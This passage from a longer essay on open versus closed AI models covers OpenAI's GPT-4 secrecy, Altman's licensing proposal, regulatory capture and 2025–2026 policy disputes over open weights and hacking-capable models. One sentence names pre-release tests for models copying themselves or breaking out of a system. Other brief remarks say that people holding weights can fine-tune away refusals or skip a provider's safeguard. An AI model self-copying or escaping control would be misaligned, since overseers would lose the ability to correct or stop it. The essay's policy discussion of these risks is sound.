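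Most of these companies are less open than OpenAssistant was. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A developer can adapt such a model but cannot rebuild it if the company stops publishing. The report describes one alternative, in which a Swiss public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. This approach depends on public funding instead of on companies.

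### The gap in late 2026

Kilcher predicted in the 2023 interview that one or two generations of significantly better open models would follow. According to SemiAnalysis, open models overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1, almost 20 months after ChatGPT's launch. The lag is now much shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that the lag has averaged four months since January.

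*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. Even so, users of open-weight models in 2026 are some months behind, compared with well over a year for OpenAssistant's users.

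That user still has to wait for the company. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that when Moonshot launched the model on October 23, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the index it cited. Kimi was itself available only through Moonshot's service at that point, though Moonshot promised to release the weights by November 4. Hardware is another obstacle. LAION had wanted OpenAssistant to run on a single high-end consumer graphics card, but a model of Kimi K3's size cannot run on one.

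## OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 and its call for government licensing

On March 14, 2023, while volunteers were still writing conversations for OpenAssistant, OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a 98-page technical report that described what the model could do but omitted its size, architecture, training data, hardware and training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". For GPT-3, it had published the model's size and the main sources of its training data.

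Kilcher analyzed the launch in a video, *GPT-4 Is Here! What We Know So Far*. On the Super Data Science podcast in November 2023, he said of ChatGPT that OpenAI had "gone full business and didn't even say how they did it exactly". The complaint fits GPT-4 better, since the InstructGPT paper had at least described a method that OpenAssistant could follow.

Many researchers agreed with him. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic, wrote a viral Twitter thread, which he later reposted as *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023). He argued that nobody could judge where GPT-4 was unsafe to use without knowing the biases in its training data. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that the GPT-4 paper was "masquerading as research", though he accepted that a company may want to stop competitors from copying its product.

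Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision. Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quotes him as saying that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop and that many others wanted to build the same thing. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work openly in its early years, because AI would eventually become so powerful that people could easily do great harm with it. But according to Fortune (2023), he said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". On GPT-4, Sutskever largely confirmed Kilcher's description of a company protecting its business.

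### Withholding a method and withholding weights

Sutskever's argument about harm applies much more strongly to weights than to methods. Publishing the method mainly helps rich competitors, because repeating GPT-4's training still takes an enormous amount of computing power. Anyone with the weights can run the model, or fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Keeping methods secret may still have some safety benefit, since a rich competitor could be a careless company or a hostile government.

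The safety argument for secrecy is weakest for the training data. A list of sources would have helped researchers look for bias and authors find out whether OpenAI had used their work, and it is hard to see how it would have helped criminals. Schmidt suspected that OpenAI also wanted to avoid lawsuits. Artists were suing Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, whose training images came from a searchable public dataset.

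OpenAI could also have shown its methods to some outsiders without publishing them. In the GPT-4 report, it committed to independent auditing and planned to give further technical details to outside advisers. Outsiders with that kind of access can answer some of Schmidt's questions, but the arrangement doesn't help someone who wants to build a competing model, as Kilcher did.

Kilcher points out that OpenAI cannot fully protect even a closed model from imitation. In *KIs, Open-Source, Openwashing* (2023), his German slides for a talk at the Swiss conference DINAcon, he notes that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train a competing model on its models' outputs. He then imagines a customer who accepts the terms and publishes a large number of outputs, but doesn't break the ban because he trains nothing. Someone else, who never accepted the terms and so isn't bound by them, uses the published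 outputs to train a competitor. RAILs have the same weakness as contracts, but here it hurts a company that doesn't release its weights.

### Altman's proposal

On May 16, 2023, two months after GPT-4 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed that a federal agency license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licenses of developers that broke its safety standards, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The Decoder adds that developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or breaking out of a system, and that independent auditors would check the process. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, thought existing agencies could do the job. BigDATAwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response*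 (2023) reports that the proposal met with both disdain and applause outside the hearing.

Kilcher, who had devoted a video to the hearing, discussed regulation again on the podcast that November. The host, Jon Krohn, described two camps. One wants powerful models kept proprietary so that someone can control who uses them, while the other wants them open so that as many people as possible can look for risks. Kilcher found the first idea strange, because "the proprietary will be able to control the rest". He said the big proprietary companies draft and lobby for "every big regulation", and he described OpenAI's aim as making sure "that no one catches up with us".

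This is a charge of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the firms they govern. Kilcher gave only the conclusion on the podcast. The usual argument is that legislators know less about a new technology than the companies that make it, so they rely on those companies for advice, and the largest can afford the most lobbyists. A license also costs roughly the same for every applicant. Suppose that the tests, audits and lawyers cost $5 million per model. A company spending $500 million on a model pays one percent more, while a university group with a total budget of $2 million cannot afford to apply. Licensing therefore protects established companies from newcomers at a small cost to those companies.

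Licensing poses a further problem for open weights, even if everyone involved is honest. If the agency revoked OpenAI's license, OpenAI could switch the model off, but a developer that had published its weights could not recall them. An agency that wanted to be able to enforce its revocations would have good reason to refuse any open release above the threshold.

### Whether a threshold would spare open models

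Altman told the senators that he did not want licensing to slow down small startups or open-source efforts. *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing* (Gorrell) describes the plan as one for larger companies such as Google and OpenAI. In the hearing transcript published by Hendrix (2023), Altman discusses two ways to decide which models need a license. Regulators could set a threshold based on the computing used to make a model, which is easy to measure, or they could define the abilities that require a license. He preferred the second but thought it would be harder.

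In 2023 this answer was fair for projects like OpenAssistant, whose chatbots were much less capable than GPT-4. It is less reassuring about open models in general, because they can be large too. Large companies make the best ones today, and if regulators set a threshold at the level of the best closed model, an open model would probably reach it within a year.

Licensing could also hurt small projects that stay below the threshold, because they build on other people's base models. OpenAssistant would not have needed a license to fine-tune LLaMA, but it could not have done so if Meta had been unable to release the weights. As training methods improve, developers also need less computing to reach the same ability, so regulators who base the threshold on computing must either lower it, which brings in smaller developers, or let increasingly capable models go unlicensed.

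Kilcher's claim about "every big regulation" is too sweeping, as the European Union's AI Act shows. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that it contains exemptions for open source. Developers of open models avoid some of the documentation duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Large companies did try to shape the Act, but they included developers of open models. Meta had lobbied against it, as had European companies that release open models, including France's Mistral. These developers got part of what they wanted, though the exemption doesn't cover the most capable models.

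In his DINAcon slides, he made the more modest forecast that politicians would probably act reactively. This fits the Act fairly well, since the European Commission proposed it in 2021 and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT made such models famous.

### What a company's interest proves

Licensing could be a good idea even if Kilcher was right about OpenAI's motives, because a rule can protect established companies and the public at the same time. Drug approval favors companies that can pay for clinical trials, and it also keeps dangerous drugs off the market. To reject licensing, one has to argue that the danger from AI is small, that licenses would not reduce it, or that their drawbacks would outweigh their benefits.

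On the podcast Kilcher came closest to such an argument when he said that history had sided with the open camp "in almost every single case". Open-source software has a good record on security, but the comparison with weights is imperfect. Programmers can find a fault by reading source code and send in a correction, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so people mostly find a model's faults by using it. Kilcher told Krohn that developers can fine-tune a fault away only once they can name it. More users will name more faults, which favors openness. But only people who install the new version get the correction, and anyone who likes the fault will keep the old one.

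He also accused "doomers" and habitual critics of exaggerating AI's dangers for clicks and money, and thought audiences should adjust for this. That is sensible if it means checking claims more carefully when the people making them stand to benefit. It applies equally to a YouTuber whose audience likes open models and to the investors who made the same case. Fortune's article on regulatory capture featured the venture capitalists Bill Gurley and Marc Andreessen, who fund companies that compete with established ones.

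Kilcher and Sutskever disagree less directly than it seems. Sutskever's case against openness depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. When Krohn asked where the field was heading, Kilcher said he had "absolutely no idea", and he declined to discuss whether AI might destroy humanity. Someone that uncertain can reasonably oppose restricting the models of 2023, but needs some view about later models to oppose restricting those too.

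### OpenAI's change of position

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing about competition with China. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025) reports that this time he warned against rules that would slow American companies. He said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, according to a summary that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Altman did not think the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards for AI, though he said it could help. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) called the hearing a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders.

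OpenAI's rejection of licensing in 2025 is hard to reconcile with Kilcher's account. If OpenAI wanted licensing to keep competitors out, it had even more reason to want it by then, because it had more competitors. OpenAI may ask for whatever suits it at the time, and by 2025 it may have had more to gain from a friendly Congress than from licensing. But an explanation that fits both the request for licensing and the rejection of it predicts very little.

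In August 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They found it was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added little to what existing open models could do. The test directly tried to measure what releasing the model would add, which was the easier to answer of the two things Kilcher had demanded of his critics over GPT-4chan.

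Sutskever predicted in 2023 that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. By July 2026, much of the industry was publicly saying the opposite. As American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter supporting open models. The AI Daily Brief's *Big Tech Unites for Open Source AI—and Against Anthropic* (2026) reports that Palantir co-signed it and that the heads of Google, Microsoft and Meta backed it. OpenAI joined only after public pressure, and Anthropic refused to join.

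Neither the letter nor Altman's testimony settles whether Kilcher is right. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and several of the other companies gain when free models take business from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal also suits its business, since open models compete with the ones it sells. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI, offered a better explanation of the split than financial interest. He argued that most of the letter's supporters do not really believe AI will become as powerful and dangerous as people inside the leading laboratories expect.

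Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, supported open models but warned that Chinese companies could face sanctions for covert distillation, or secretly training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Kilcher had shown in 2023, with his example of the two people, that a contract could do little to prevent this, but governments have stronger tools.

Congress has returned to something like Altman's original idea. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a license because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third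 parties. Unless such a law treated downloaded copies separately, it could burden developers of open-weight models the most, because they can't monitor those copies or switch them off.

### The case for withholding weights in 2026

The best current argument for keeping weights closed is the risk of hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at breaking into software. Selected organizations got access first so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Unlike GPT-4chan, Mythos Preview had an ability that no public model was known to have.

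The advantage is temporary. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. By that measure, the best open models in mid-October were about as good as the closed models of March or April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The estimate is too coarse to show whether any open model had matched Mythos itself, but it suggests how long defenders can expect to have before open models catch up.

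In six months, a large software company can search its code with the restricted model, fix the flaws it finds and send out updates. Not everyone will have installed those updates by then, and some hospitals and factories run equipment that nobody has updated in years. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software benefit only if the developer includes them among the selected organizations. Releasing the weights openly would let these volunteers use the same tool without anyone's permission, but attackers would get it on the same day.

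When Anthropic opened a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, it added a safeguard that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anyone who held Fable's weights could skip that step. But the safeguard covers only Anthropic's models, and an attacker who can download an equally capable one doesn't need to get around it. Anthropic also can't extend the delay by itself, because its length depends on how quickly other developers catch up and whether they then publish their weights.
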